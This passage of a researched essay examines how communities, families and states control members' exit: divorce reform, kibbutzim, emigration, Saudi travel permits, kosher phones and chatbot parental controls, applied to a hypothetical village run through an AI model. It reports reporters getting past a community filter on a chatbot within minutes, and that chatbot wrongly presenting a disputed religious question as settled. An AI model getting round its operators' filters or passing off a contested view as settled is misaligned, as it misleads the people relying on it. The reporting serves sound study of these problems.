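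Before the reforms, women's suicide rates had not been falling faster in the reforming states than elsewhere. Most of the later fall was among women aged 25 to 65, who had more reason to care about divorce law than teenagers or the very old. Both facts support the view that the reforms caused the fall. However, the effect took 20 years to build up, and much else could have changed in that time. When Stevenson and Wolfers allowed each state its own long-run trend, the estimates shrank slightly and became too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the reforms had no effect.

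The evidence on domestic violence is weaker because the first survey took place in 1976, after 31 states had already changed their laws. Interviewers asked 2,102 households that year and 3,874 in 1985 whether either spouse had pushed, slapped, beaten or threatened the other with a weapon in the past year. Violence by husbands fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. That gap of roughly four points is about a third of the average rate of 11.7%. Violence by wives also fell, most clearly severe violence.

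The interviewers spoke only to couples who lived together, so the rate of violence could have fallen because violent couples separated. A rough calculation suggests this was only part of the reason. Out of 100 couples, about 12 husbands had been violent, and the reforms seem to have reduced that number by about four. But the reforms reduced the share of people who were married by only 1 or 2% over a decade. Even if every extra divorce ended a violent marriage, divorce would explain only about half of the fall. Presumably, some husbands also stopped hitting wives who stayed, as one would hope when wives have a right to leave.

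Murders of women by their husbands fell by about 10%, but the fall may have started before the reforms and was too small to distinguish statistically from the trend in other murders. An analysis by Thomas Dee, which covered only 1968 to 1978, found a large increase in the number of husbands killed by their wives. Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear change, and they drew no conclusion because their estimates varied so much with small changes in method.

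### Easier divorce in Mexico

Spain also saw less partner violence after it made divorce easier, according to idw, a German science news service. In Mexico, partner violence seems to have risen instead. Garcia-Ramos (2021), in *Divorce laws and intimate partner violence*, compared Mexican states that introduced unilateral divorce at different times. She found no change in men's violence against their partners in the short term but an increase of 3.7 percentage points in the long term.

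Calabresi, in *Don't Leave Me Alone*, re-examined the Mexican reforms with a method designed for effects that differ between places or change over time. Older methods sometimes use early-reforming states as the comparison for late ones, which can mislead if violence in the early states is still changing because of their own reform. Calabresi found a 7.2% rise in physical violence between five and nine years after the reform, but no significant change earlier or later, or in other forms of abuse. The two studies agree that violence rose after a delay but disagree about whether the rise lasted.

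Backlash is the obvious explanation, but the results don't establish it. A husband who knows his wife can leave may use violence to frighten her into staying or to punish her for trying. The delay is some evidence against this, because a husband afraid of losing his wife would probably react soon after the law changed. But the backlash could have come late if couples took years to learn about the law or to see neighbours use it. A man trying to keep his wife at home might also control her money and isolate her, yet Calabresi found no significant rise in other forms of abuse.

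The figures also depend on who stays married. If four of 12 violent couples in a group of 100 divorce, the rate among the remaining 96 falls from 12% to about 8%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. This selection would make a reform look better than it was, so it can't by itself explain a rise in the rate. Easier divorce may also change who marries, which could raise or lower the rate. Bobonis, Castro and Morales (2025), in *Legal reforms, conditional cash transfers, and intimate partner violence*, conclude that selection into and out of marriage explains an important part of the long-term pattern in Mexico.

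Having her own income may not protect a woman from abuse. In her 2018 thesis, *Three essays on the economics of crime and gender*, Garcia-Ramos found that physical, emotional and economic abuse of Mexican women was more common when their income was low or high relative to their partner's than when it was in between. Sexual violence rose steadily with a woman's relative income. An income paid into a wife's own account could therefore put her in danger at home unless she also had somewhere safe to go.

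The American and Mexican results can both be true, because the same law can help a woman who has a refuge, a job and a court that will act quickly, and endanger a woman who has none of these. Neither set of studies shows that this explains the difference between the two countries, but it would be unwise to assume that Ruth would be safer as soon as she gained a right to leave.

### Shared wealth in the kibbutz

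The closest large-scale parallel to Ruth's common fund is the Israeli kibbutz, a voluntary community whose members own their property together. The average kibbutz has about 400 members, like her village. Until the late 1980s, nearly all kibbutzim also divided their income equally. The economist Ran Abramitzky explained in Stanford Magazine that people who left could take their skills with them, but not their house or any share of the common property.

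Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, argues that kibbutzim could share income equally because members who left lost their share of the common property, which discouraged the most productive from leaving. Suppose half the members of a kibbutz could earn $60,000 a year in the city and the other half $40,000, and that they produce the same amounts on the kibbutz. Equal sharing gives everyone $50,000, so the higher earners would make $10,000 more in the city. They will stay only if the houses, the pool and the other common property are worth at least $10,000 a year to each of them. When the two groups are the same size, the common property must be worth at least half the gap between high and low earnings to each higher earner.

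If it is worth only $6,000, equal sharing gives everyone $56,000 and the higher earners leave. The kibbutz could keep them by giving them $60,000 and everyone else $52,000. A community that grows poorer must choose between losing its most productive members and giving them more than the rest.

Abramitzky used a financial crisis to test this. In 1985 an Israeli government programme to stop inflation suddenly made many kibbutzim's loans much harder to repay. How badly each kibbutz suffered depended largely on when it had borrowed. Kibbutzim had previously guaranteed one another's debts, but new regulations ended this. Kibbutzim with similar living standards now differed greatly in wealth, which Abramitzky attributes mostly to luck.

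Among 184 kibbutzim, the wealthier ones stayed more equal. A one standard deviation increase in wealth raised the chance that a kibbutz still shared everything equally from about 14% to 26%. Kibbutzim with more socialist voters also stayed more equal, but wealth alone explained 14% of the variation in equality and ideology alone only 6%. During the period when all kibbutzim still shared equally, the wealthier ones also lost fewer members, while the strength of their socialism made no measurable difference to how many left. If Ruth's village is similar, its new clinic may do more than its sermons to keep people from leaving.

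The result on departures should be treated with some caution because Abramitzky measured wealth after the crisis. Losing its best engineers might have made a kibbutz a worse credit risk, so low wealth may have been a result of departures as well as a cause of them.

More than 20% of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995, most of them aged between 20 and 40. Abramitzky linked individuals' answers in the censuses of those two years and found that members with at least a high-school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave. People in highly skilled jobs were also more likely to leave. Once in the city, leavers earned more than comparable people who had grown up there. *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which discusses Abramitzky's later book, warns against generalising from these 12 years to the kibbutz's much longer history.

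Kibbutzim paid for 14 years of schooling for each child, so people who left had an education even though they had no house. Ruth would leave with neither, but an assistant that taught chemistry to every child would make her village more like a kibbutz in this respect. The elders might then lose their brightest young people.

The threat of departures also seems to have changed how kibbutzim paid their members. Many that had lost wealth began basing pay partly on what each member earned. This fits the prediction that leaders make concessions to people they need. But the engineers gained from the change, while members who couldn't earn much anywhere got less. A right to leave can strengthen members with good alternatives at the expense of those without any.

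Kibbutz members also watched one another closely long before AI. They worked together, ate in one dining hall and gossiped a great deal. A veteran of the first kibbutz recalled that nobody said a word to one man who had shirked his work, but the atmosphere around him at supper made him leave the next morning. Close observation drove him out, which suggests that elders who can watch every member won't necessarily want all of them to stay.

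### People who leave and people who can't

Leaving an Amish or ultra-Orthodox community can be harder than leaving a kibbutz, because people raised there may get very little secular schooling, as Yochonon Lowen did. Surveys of former members can record what they lacked when they left and what they lost by leaving, but not how many others wanted to leave and failed.

Retention rates, which measure the share of a community's children who stay as adults, have a similar weakness. Suppose two villages each raise 100 children and keep 85 of them. In one village all 85 are content, but in the other, 30 of the 85 would leave if they could afford to. Both have a retention rate of 85%, though the second village has a serious problem.

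Suppose a researcher interviews the 15 people who left the second village and learns that 12 had a relative outside who gave them a bed. Suppose also that only three of the 30 people who are stuck there have such a relative. Then only 15 of the 45 people who wanted to leave had help. A researcher who relied on the interviews could wrongly conclude that most people who want to leave can find help, because the interviews leave out the people who stayed because they had no bed to go to.

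Recruitment can bias the findings in the other direction. A researcher who finds leavers through a charity that supports them will meet many people who struggled, and few who moved in with relatives and quickly found work. A better study would privately question everyone who grew up in the community, including those who stayed. That is difficult where leaders control communication, as in ultra-Orthodox communities that filter members' phones.

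### Emigration and protest at home

Studies of emigration from Sweden and Mexico have tested Hirschman's two claims about exit and voice and reached opposite conclusions. About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. Sweden's trade unions and its Social Democratic Party developed in the same period, and Karadja and Prawitz argue in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019) that emigration helped them grow.

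Karadja and Prawitz used the weather to estimate how emigration affected local politics. Comparing places with many and few emigrants wouldn't be enough, because a harsh local employer could cause both emigration and protest. Severe frosts between 1864 and 1867 ruined harvests and set off the first wave of departures. A frost caused more emigration from places near Gothenburg or Malmö, the ports from which nearly all emigrants sailed. Relatives then followed, often on prepaid tickets from America, so the combination of frost and distance to a port predicts how many people left each place over the next 50 years. The method works only if that combination affected local politics only through emigration.

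According to Karadja and Prawitz's 2016 draft, doubling a municipality's emigration over 30 years raised membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party by about 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality to around the 90th percentile. Places with more emigration also had more strikers in the 1909 general strike, more left-wing voters and higher welfare spending. Temperance lodges and free churches, which had strong American influences, did not gain members in the same way, so American ideas arriving in letters home probably weren't the cause.

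In a post for the World Bank, Karadja argues that union members risked being fired and blacklisted, and that the option of emigrating made this risk easier to bear. In the town of Ljusne, for example, one employer owned every building and banned union and political organising. After a clash in 1906, he had the leading activists fired, the local police threatened others with eviction, and more than 100 workers emigrated. One activist later said that Ljusne and America had been the only two places in the world for them. The workers could defy their employer because they could emigrate, but when they did, Ljusne lost the people most willing to stand up to him.

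The Swedish result is in dispute. Pettersson-Lidbom (2020), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, objected that about 30% of all Swedish emigrants are missing from the data and that this biases the estimates. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, replied that two tests showed no such bias and that their results held when they changed the controls. Pettersson-Lidbom's revised comment, *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), added that Karadja and Prawitz had not controlled for moves within Sweden, even though a failed harvest could also have sent people to the nearest Swedish town. The abstract in Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022) concludes that the results don't hold up with more suitable controls, a valid calculation of statistical uncertainty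 or a better measure of emigration. Until somebody resolves these objections, the study is suggestive at best.

The political scientist Emily Sellars found that emigration weakened protest in Mexico. After the Mexican Revolution, peasants could petition the government for land from large estates. According to Frim-Abrams (2024) in *Seminar Summary*, a report of a talk by Sellars, this was dangerous because landowners might attack petitioners and officials might punish them while they waited. Many peasants could go to the United States instead, until the stock market crash of 1929 largely closed that route.

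Sellars (2016) compared areas of high and low emigration before and after the crash. Land reform lagged in the high-emigration areas before 1929, and after 1930 the pattern reversed. A change that affected the whole country equally, such as a government friendlier to peasants, wouldn't produce that reversal. But the crash also sent migrants home, and Sellars partly credits them for the later campaigns. So the reversal may be due partly to returning migrants and not only to their neighbours being unable to leave.

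In a summary of her book for the University of Oxford, Sellars describes two ways exit can discourage protest. People who can leave put less effort into a risky campaign. Everyone else, including people who cannot leave, then expects the campaign to fail and stays out too. If Ruth's two fellow bookkeepers had good offers in town, her neighbours might decide that a campaign for a vote on the fund was hopeless before she started one.

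None of this justifies closing exits to encourage protest, because someone who can neither leave nor complain safely is worse off than someone who can at least leave. Sellars also studied El Salvador, where people who organised faced severe repression.

The two countries may have differed because Swedish elites needed the people who were leaving. Landowners feared a shortage of workers, and others feared a shortage of soldiers. A government commission produced 21 volumes on the problem and recommended political reforms to persuade people to stay. In Mexico, peasants wanted the landowners' estates, and some landowners encouraged them to emigrate. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, both fit the bargaining models, in which a threat to leave works only on leaders who would lose something if people left.

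Departures can also change what the remaining people want. *Emigration and radical right populism* reports that when people leave present-day Swedish voting precincts, the radical right gains votes there and the Social Democrats lose the most. This happens partly because the remaining voters differ from those who left, and partly because they resent the decline of the place. If Ruth and her friends left, the elders might face a village that is more conservative as well as quieter.

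In a 1993 essay, Hirschman concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other in East Germany in the autumn of 1989. Some demonstrators in Leipzig shouted that they wanted out, and others answered that they were staying. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) compared East German counties and found that, up to a point, emigration was followed by more protest, because it showed people that their neighbours were unhappy too. Beyond that point it was followed by less, because it broke up the networks of friends and colleagues that protests depended on. Their result suggests that whether exit helps or harms voice can depend on how many people have already left.

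### Conditions for applying these results to AI

None of these researchers studied AI, so their findings apply to Ruth's village only under certain conditions. The American divorce results apply only if a member can plan in private and rely on an authority that her family or elders don't control. A wife in 1975 could talk to a lawyer before her husband knew. A husband who can read his wife's questions to the household's AI assistant might find out weeks earlier, and any backlash could begin before she has a lawyer or a place to stay.

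The kibbutz results depend on what skills are worth outside. Suppose AI takes over much of the skilled work in the city, cutting what the skilled member could earn there from $60,000 to $44,000, while the less skilled member could still earn $40,000. The gap is now $4,000, so common property worth $2,000 a year is enough to keep both members, compared with $10,000 before. If AI instead raised the skilled member's city wage to $80,000, the common property would have to be worth $20,000 a year. AI could therefore make it easier or harder for a wealthy community to keep its skilled members, depending on which workers it replaces.

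Emigration helps dissenters mainly when leaders still need the people who might leave. Elders whose AI assistant does the accounts and plans the deliveries are in some ways more like the Mexican landowners than the Swedish ones, and might be glad to see their critics go. The East German pattern also requires that people who stay can see how many others are unhappy. In Ruth's village, only the elders get that information, through the weekly digest.

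If similar communities adopted shared assistants in different years, researchers could test some of this directly by comparing departures, wages and complaints before and after adoption, much as Stevenson and Wolfers compared states. The researchers would need to interview people who had left, people who were content to stay and people who wanted to leave but couldn't, and to reach them without going through the assistant.

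## Digital tools that families, communities and states already use on members

Several existing tools do part of what the elders' assistant does in Ruth's village. Most are ordinary software that checks a list or follows a fixed rule. AI appears mainly in chatbots, in the filters that communities put on chatbots, and in cameras that recognise faces.

### A father's permission to travel

Saudis use Absher, an Interior Ministry platform, to renew passports and pay traffic fines. Every Saudi woman had a male guardian, usually her father, husband, brother or son, and Human Rights Watch (2019) described how he could use Absher to grant or refuse her permission to travel abroad. Employers could also use it to approve or reject a foreign worker's request to leave the country.

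None of this required AI, and the rule that women needed a guardian's permission to travel was older than Absher. Guardians used to sign paper forms, and Absher made it quicker to refuse or grant permission. Two sisters, Maha and Wafa al-Subaie, fled to Georgia in 2019 after using their father's phone to authorise their own journey. Human Rights Watch wanted Apple and Google to ban apps expressly designed to violate rights, but removing Absher from phones would have left the permission rule in force and prevented the sisters from getting around it as they did.

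On 2 August 2019, just after Saudi Arabia published a reform of its travel rules for women in the official gazette, the Absher platform still let men control women's travel. Less than three weeks later, officials began letting women over 21 get passports and go abroad without a guardian's permission. Women would soon apply for their own passports through Absher, according to Saudi Gazette's *Jawazat issues passports to Saudi women thru Absher*. The same platform could therefore be used to restrict women's travel or to enable it, depending on the law.

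The reform left gaps. Human Rights Watch warned that a guardian might still ask a court to stop a woman from travelling. Family members under 21 also still need a travel permit, which their guardian must log in to Absher to obtain, according to Okaz's *«الجوازات» تتيح استخراج تصاريح سفر أقل من 21 عاماً إلكترونياً* (2026). At 19, Ruth would need her father to do this, unless she qualified for the student exception that Saudi Gazette (2019) mentions. A married woman who is allowed to travel may still be unable to afford to leave, because a 2022 law ties a wife's financial support to obedience, according to Rainbo's *Women’s Rights in Saudi Arabia*.

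### Tracking a partner

Elsewhere, a controlling husband can monitor his wife without a government platform by secretly installing stalkerware on her phone, which lets him read her messages or follow her location. The security company Kaspersky found stalkerware on the phones of about 31,000 of its users in 2023, a count that excludes people who don't use its products. Many partners can track each other's location without stalkerware because they turned on location sharing when they were on good terms.

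Some phone features can help a woman who wants to stop the tracking. Apple's Safety Check, introduced in 2022, lets her see who has access to her location and cut them all off at once. Since 2024, iPhones and Android phones have been able to warn their owners that an unknown Bluetooth tracker is moving with them.

A partner who tracks a woman's location will probably notice when it disappears. If he is violent, she may be in most danger just after she regains her privacy, so support organisations often advise her to use a different device to plan and to find somewhere safe before she removes any tracker.

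### Parents and chatbots

AI companies began adding parental controls to chatbots in 2025. OpenAI launched them for ChatGPT that September, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as image generation, and tighten the filter on sensitive content.

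The parent can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes two cases in which the parent may learn something about them. If automated systems detect signs of serious self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. OpenAI also tells the parent if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. It shares only what it thinks the teenager's safety requires. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent learns of it if the teenager does. The controls end when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older.

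These rules protect a teenager's privacy much better than the elders' digest protects Ruth's. Meta chose a middle course in October 2025, when it announced that parents would see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI but not the conversations themselves. A list of topics could still be enough to reveal a teenager's secret.

OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, but thinks it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. Suppose 10,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 20 of them are in acute danger. If the system catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 500 of the others, parents receive 36 alerts, 20 of them false. Frightening 20 families by mistake is probably justified if each of the other 16 warnings might save a life.

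The calculation changes when the parent is part of the danger. If 5% of parents would respond with punishment or violence, about two of the 36 alerts would go to them, and perhaps more, since a hostile parent can be a cause of a teenager's distress. A boy might tell ChatGPT that he is gay and wants to die because his father would throw him out. The alert wouldn't include his words, but his father would ask what was wrong. If the boy had unlinked the accounts beforehand, ChatGPT would have notified his father of that too.

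Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) quotes an OpenAI official as saying the company wanted to balance teenagers' privacy with their safety. Adults can already name one trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if it detects a serious risk of suicide, but teenagers can link only to a parent or guardian. Letting teenagers also name an aunt or a school counsellor would improve that balance and protect them better, though many parents would object to someone else hearing first.

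### Kosher phones and the numbers that identify them

Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews in Israel have the most developed community system. The Rabbinical Committee for Communications worked with phone companies to create "kosher" phones. *Haredi Society and the Internet*, a 2022 INSS analysis, says these phones have no internet, text messages or camera. *All About Kosher Numbers*, a guide from the seller Cellular Israel, says a kosher SIM card locks if the customer puts it into an ordinary phone.

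The committee also decides which numbers the phones can't call. In February 2026, Army Radio reported that tens of thousands of numbers were blocked, including the psychiatric line of a national suicide-prevention hotline and the Child Welfare Council, according to The Jerusalem Post. One phone company replied that subscribers had signed agreements letting the committee choose which numbers to block. Somfalvi and Lukash reported in *'Kosher' phones blocking sex abuse helplines* that some ultra-Orthodox Jews had sued earlier over blocked hotlines for victims of sexual abuse.

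The blocking uses a list of numbers and no AI. A subscriber can phone the rabbis and ask them to unblock a number, but a woman who wanted to call a sexual-abuse hotline, for example, would have to tell them so. Most people in her position would presumably rather borrow a phone.

Kosher phone numbers have recognisable digits, so anyone who sees a member's number can tell which kind of phone she has. In 2022 Israel's communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, tried to change this with a reform that would have let adults keep their numbers when they switched to a smartphone, according to The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines*. The committee petitioned the Supreme Court, which postponed the reform. In July 2024 parliament instead passed a law under which users who give up a kosher phone also lose the number. The Jerusalem Post put the number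 of kosher phone users at about 600,000.

Losing a phone number can make leaving harder, though it matters much less than losing a house or a child. An electrician could lose customers, and a woman who has quietly begun to doubt would have to give her mother a new number that reveals the switch. *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, a study of 1,905 posts on an ultra-Orthodox forum, found that members saw the numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power.

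Haredi politicians defended the law by saying that members choose whether to join the system and that many want it. Opponents answered that the law gives the committee leverage over anyone who chooses a different phone. INSS says that outside pressure tends to make the community more rigid, which is similar to Parekh's warning about communities under attack.

The opponents are right to object to the number, though not necessarily to the filter. An adult who wants a phone without internet should be able to buy one, and Hendel's reform would have let her. The law is an internal restriction in Kymlicka's sense because it exists partly to show who has switched to a smartphone. Supporters concede this when they argue, fairly, that nobody could learn anything from a kosher number if people could keep it after buying a smartphone.

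Members find ways around the system. In a 2020 government survey that INSS cites, 61% of ultra-Orthodox Jews used the internet, although 70% had no mobile phone with internet access. The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK* reported in September 2026 that students at a Jerusalem religious college could use a loophole to install almost any app on their approved phones. A month earlier, High Court justice Yitzchak Amit said that a significant share of ultra-Orthodox Jews carry a kosher phone for show and a smartphone for real use. Shas, an ultra-Orthodox party, called the remark brazen and mocking.

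Hundreds of thousands of users of basic phones didn't receive early warnings of Iranian missiles, according to JNS's *Ultra-Orthodox using basic cell phones miss missiles alerts*. The state is making kosher phones easier to live with. A law passed in July 2026 requires public bodies to send kosher-phone users voice messages instead of digital notices so that they don't miss deadlines, according to Arutz Sheva's *בשורה לבעלי הטלפונים הכשרים* (2026). In November, Israel's largest health fund said it was developing a conversational phone service for booking appointments and describing symptoms. These measures help people who want to stay but don't make it easier to switch to a smartphone.

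### Religious bans on AI and religious chatbots

Kosher phones can't open websites, but they can make calls, which AI services can now answer. In January 2026, more than a dozen ultra-Orthodox leaders met in Lakewood, New Jersey, partly because AI services that work by text message could reach phones without a browser. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that they planned a day of fasting and technical measures to block the services. By late February, several makers of kosher phones had blocked AI chatbots. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), a bulletin for Jewish educators, Let's Talk Tech admitted that anyone could set up a new forwarding number and that nobody could track them all.

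Some Hasidic groups, ultra-Orthodox communities that each follow their own rabbinic leaders, have made stricter rules on AI. In 2025 the Karlin-Stolin community barred teenagers from using AI on their own and told adults to use it only for specific, necessary information. In February 2026 senior rabbis of the Gur community banned every kind of conversation with AI, even for work. They allowed some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture, under the supervision of a community centre, Israel National News reported.

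Some of the rabbis' concerns go beyond control. One rabbi at the Lakewood meeting feared that people who get used to agreeable chatbots won't be able to handle friction with other people. Secular critics share this worry, and the experiments on flattering chatbots give it some support.

A less drastic approach is to filter the chatbot. NetFree, an Israeli filtering company, adds its own instructions to AI conversations and, on rabbis' advice, restricts questions about faith and the Torah. It warns that an AI may not follow the instructions perfectly. Users can also try to persuade the AI to ignore them, which they can't do with a list of blocked numbers.

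Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, tested a strictly filtered computer in Bnei Brak, an ultra-Orthodox city. Reporters posing as a religious student got past the restrictions within minutes. The chatbot discussed the harms of conversion therapy, explained theologies without a God and told them how to contact support groups. A member named David said some of his friends had abandoned stricter filters because they interfered with work. For now, these failures are evidence against the forecast of total filtering, although the filters will improve.

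The same test shows that the rabbis have a fair complaint. When the "student" said he felt he should join the army against his rabbis' advice, the chatbot told him that Jewish law clearly required it. Rabbis disagree bitterly about this, and a good adviser would have told him so instead of replacing one authority's instruction with another's.

Other communities have built assistants instead of banning them.

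| Assistant | Who made it | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Magisterium AI | A private company | About 27,000 Catholic documents in July 2025 |
| LDSBot | An independent nonprofit | A database of Latter-day Saint theology, history and scripture |
| LOGOS | A technology laboratory, with the endorsement of an Orthodox diocese in Athens | Orthodox tradition |

The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) compares Magisterium AI to a ChatGPT for Catholicism. Magisterium AI's founder plans to release a second Catholic assistant in 2027 that will also answer personal moral questions. KUER (2025) reports that LDSBot had about 1,500 users a day in August 2025. Bogdanovski reports that people use LOGOS mostly to ask about religion.

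Like the elders' assistant, these tools draw on a library that somebody chose. But a Catholic who dislikes an answer from Magisterium AI can open a different chatbot, which Ruth can't do. The reports also describe public reference tools, with no weekly digest for the clergy. A selective library restricts people much more when it is the only one they have, and more still when somebody reads their questions.

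Many religious groups have no settled policy on AI. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints added guidance to its handbook in December 2025, warning members that AI can't replace divine inspiration or relationships with other people. Leaders of other faiths told Deseret News (2026) that they hoped to learn from the guidance, and one described a knowledge gap among pastors.

### Governments that stop people from leaving

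An exit ban forbids a particular person to leave a country. International law allows such bans only under strict conditions. A government needs no advanced technology to enforce one, because passport officers can simply check each traveler's name against a computerized list.

China uses exit bans on activists, relatives of people who have fled, and people involved in business disputes. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group, estimated in its 2023 report *Trapped* that tens of thousands of people in China were under a ban at any one time. Reuters found eight times as many Chinese court cases mentioning exit bans in 2022 as in 2016, most of them civil cases. Courts don't publish every case, so both figures are rough. Many people learn of the ban only at the airport, after selling their furniture or quitting a job.

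Other governments control passports. Belarus stopped renewing them at its embassies in 2023, so emigrants whose passports are expiring must either return home, where they may be arrested, or find another country that will give them travel documents. The same year, Nicaragua took citizenship from more than 300 critics, many of whom it had already expelled. In *No Way In or Out* (2024), the American organisation Freedom House counted at least 55 governments that had restricted people's movement to punish or control them over the previous decade.

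A Russian law of 2023 automates more of the decision. It set up an electronic register of military summonses and barred men from leaving the country once they had been called up. The system is still ordinary software, but an official no longer has to decide each case, so a man who wants to leave has no official at the border to persuade.

### Emigrants whom governments follow

Some governments still target people who have left the country. Freedom House recorded 1,219 such physical incidents from 2014 to 2024, including killings, abductions, assaults and unlawful deportations. It attributed them to 48 governments, with China accounting for about 22%. The count excludes online threats and pressure on relatives, which are much more common and harder to document.

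Ruth would recognize pressure on relatives, because her parents live in a house that the elders can take back. Safeguard Defenders has described Chinese police visiting an emigrant's family to make them persuade him to return. China says its campaigns against fugitives brought back more than 12,000 people from over 120 countries in about a decade. Many of them were wanted for corruption or fraud, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many dissidents China has forced home.

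The evidence that AI helps to find emigrants is much thinner. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on code and sales material for a surveillance tool. The users said the tool searched social media for calls to protest against China in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI banned another user who had asked for help with a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. These cases show that people wanted to build such tools, but not that either tool worked or that anyone used one to catch a particular person.

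Governments' use of facial recognition is better documented at home than abroad. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that cameras with facial recognition had played an important role in the arrest of hundreds of protesters. Police detained some of them in the Moscow metro before they could reach a demonstration. A government usually doesn't control the cameras abroad, so it relies more on informers, spyware, international arrest notices and the emigrant's family at home. An emigrant is safer from facial recognition than a protester in Moscow, unless the host country's police cooperate with the emigrant's home government.

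### Help for people who leave or speak up

A young woman named Malki told Spiriton that she couldn't imagine having left her Hasidic community without AI. She had grown up believing the outside world was full of drugs and had no normal people. She was so afraid of the organisations that help people leave that she didn't contact one until a year after leaving. When her parents tried to marry her off quickly, she began asking a chatbot about everyday matters, then about jobs, anger and how to tell her parents she was leaving.

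This is close to what the optimists predicted for Ruth. Malki already had internet access, but says a chatbot was different because it answered her own questions and she didn't have to reveal herself to a person she had learned to fear. The chatbot couldn't give her a bed for the night or prove that the people in the city were kind.

Online groups can connect people who have left a community or stopped believing in it. A Reddit forum for former Mormons has attracted hundreds of thousands of people, who compare how they told their spouses or what happened to their jobs. *Hidden Heretics*, by the anthropologist Ayala Fader, describes ultra-Orthodox Jews who had lost their faith but stayed with their families, and found one another through blogs and private message groups. For them, the internet made it easier to stay without believing. Members can also see from these groups how many others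 are unhappy. The main risk is that an elder could join under a false name.

Encrypted messaging apps such as Signal protect messages as they travel between phones. They can also delete messages after a set time, which is useful if a father later checks his child's phone. Neither feature helps much if he has installed stalkerware on it, because stalkerware can copy what is on the screen.

AI translation helps people who speak only their community's language, but its errors can seriously harm them. Rest of World reported in 2023 on an Afghan woman whose asylum application had apparently gone through translation software that turned "I" into "we". Her written account seemed to contradict her interview, and a US court rejected the claim. Someone leaving a community can use a translation app to rent a room, but should have a person check anything a judge will read.

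Political dissidents are starting to use AI more deliberately. In April 2026, the Human Rights Foundation held a training camp where activists used open-source tools to build websites and set up personal AI agents. The foundation also reported that Russia had proposed rules that could ban foreign models such as ChatGPT and Claude because they send Russians' questions abroad. If the rules take effect, Russians may have to choose between an assistant that the state can supervise and one that is illegal.

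### Departures that nobody counts

It is much easier to find out what these tools can do than how many people they keep in a group or help to leave. More than 1,000 women reportedly crossed the border in Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province a few hours after the Saudi travel rule changed (Mack, 2019, *Saudi women can now travel without permission from men*). That province has a causeway to Bahrain, where many Saudis go for a day or a weekend, so the figure doesn't show how many women were leaving a family or the country for good.

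Malki's story has a similar limit. She was already thinking about leaving, and her parents were rushing to marry her off, so she might have left without a chatbot. Someone who asked a chatbot the same questions and decided to stay, or whose father found the conversation, is much less likely to talk to a reporter.

Comparing kosher phones might help show whether access to AI chatbots affects how many people leave a community, because the phones' makers blocked chatbots at different times. Suppose 10,000 young adults have phones with the block and 10,000 have phones without it. If 200 people in the first group (2%) and 220 in the second (2.2%) leave within a year, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 80,000 people in each group to have a good prospect of detecting a difference that small. They would also have to account for strict families choosing strict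 phones, and no community is known to publish a count of the people who leave.

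## What a guaranteed minimum for each member would contain and who would enforce it

To protect Ruth, a government could require the village assistant to guarantee every member a minimum of personal power. Lawmakers would have to decide what that minimum contained, and somebody would have to make the elders respect it.

### A quantity or a list

The law could state the floor as a quantity, such as 10 bits of power for everyone. Lawmakers then wouldn't have to foresee every obstacle, because any new one the elders invented should lower Ruth's score. A list of fundamental capabilities could easily miss something. Heitzig and Potham also point out that such a list is difficult to compile, and that an AI would need a deep understanding of what the entries mean.

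But Ruth can reach 1,024 goals inside the village, which is 10 bits, so the elders could lock the gate without breaking this law. She would also struggle to prove a violation, since only the AI could calculate her score. With a list, she can see for herself whether she has her school record. The list is a better guarantee of exit, and the measure works better as a warning. If Ruth's score fell sharply while she still had every item on the list, an inspector would have a reason to visit.

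### Galston's four conditions

The political philosopher William Galston offers a good starting point for the list. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he defends a liberalism that protects many ways of life, including illiberal ones. According to Green's review, also titled "Liberal Pluralism", Galston doesn't require groups to respect all the usual liberal rights internally, but he does require them to give members an effective right to leave, not just a formal one.

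Galston gives four conditions for a meaningful right to leave a group. A member must know about alternatives to her present life and be able to assess them. She must be free from brainwashing and other psychological coercion. And she must be able to take part in at least one way of life outside the group. Galston wasn't writing about AI, but each condition suggests duties for an assistant that serves a group.

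| Condition | What the assistant would have to do |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answer questions about other ways of life, and about people who left, from sources the elders didn't choose |
| Capacity | Teach every child to read, do arithmetic, understand basic science and compare conflicting sources |
| Psychological freedom | Keep a private channel that the elders can't read, and connect a member to someone outside if she asks |
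| Fitness for life outside | Release her identity papers and school record, pay out money held in her name and book her somewhere to stay |

The private channel has to come first, because without it Ruth would alert the elders by asking for anything else. The supplier, not the elders, would need to control access to it. The elders might still notice who used it, so the assistant could give every member the same private half hour each month, which Ruth could spend on college applications and her neighbour on crosswords.

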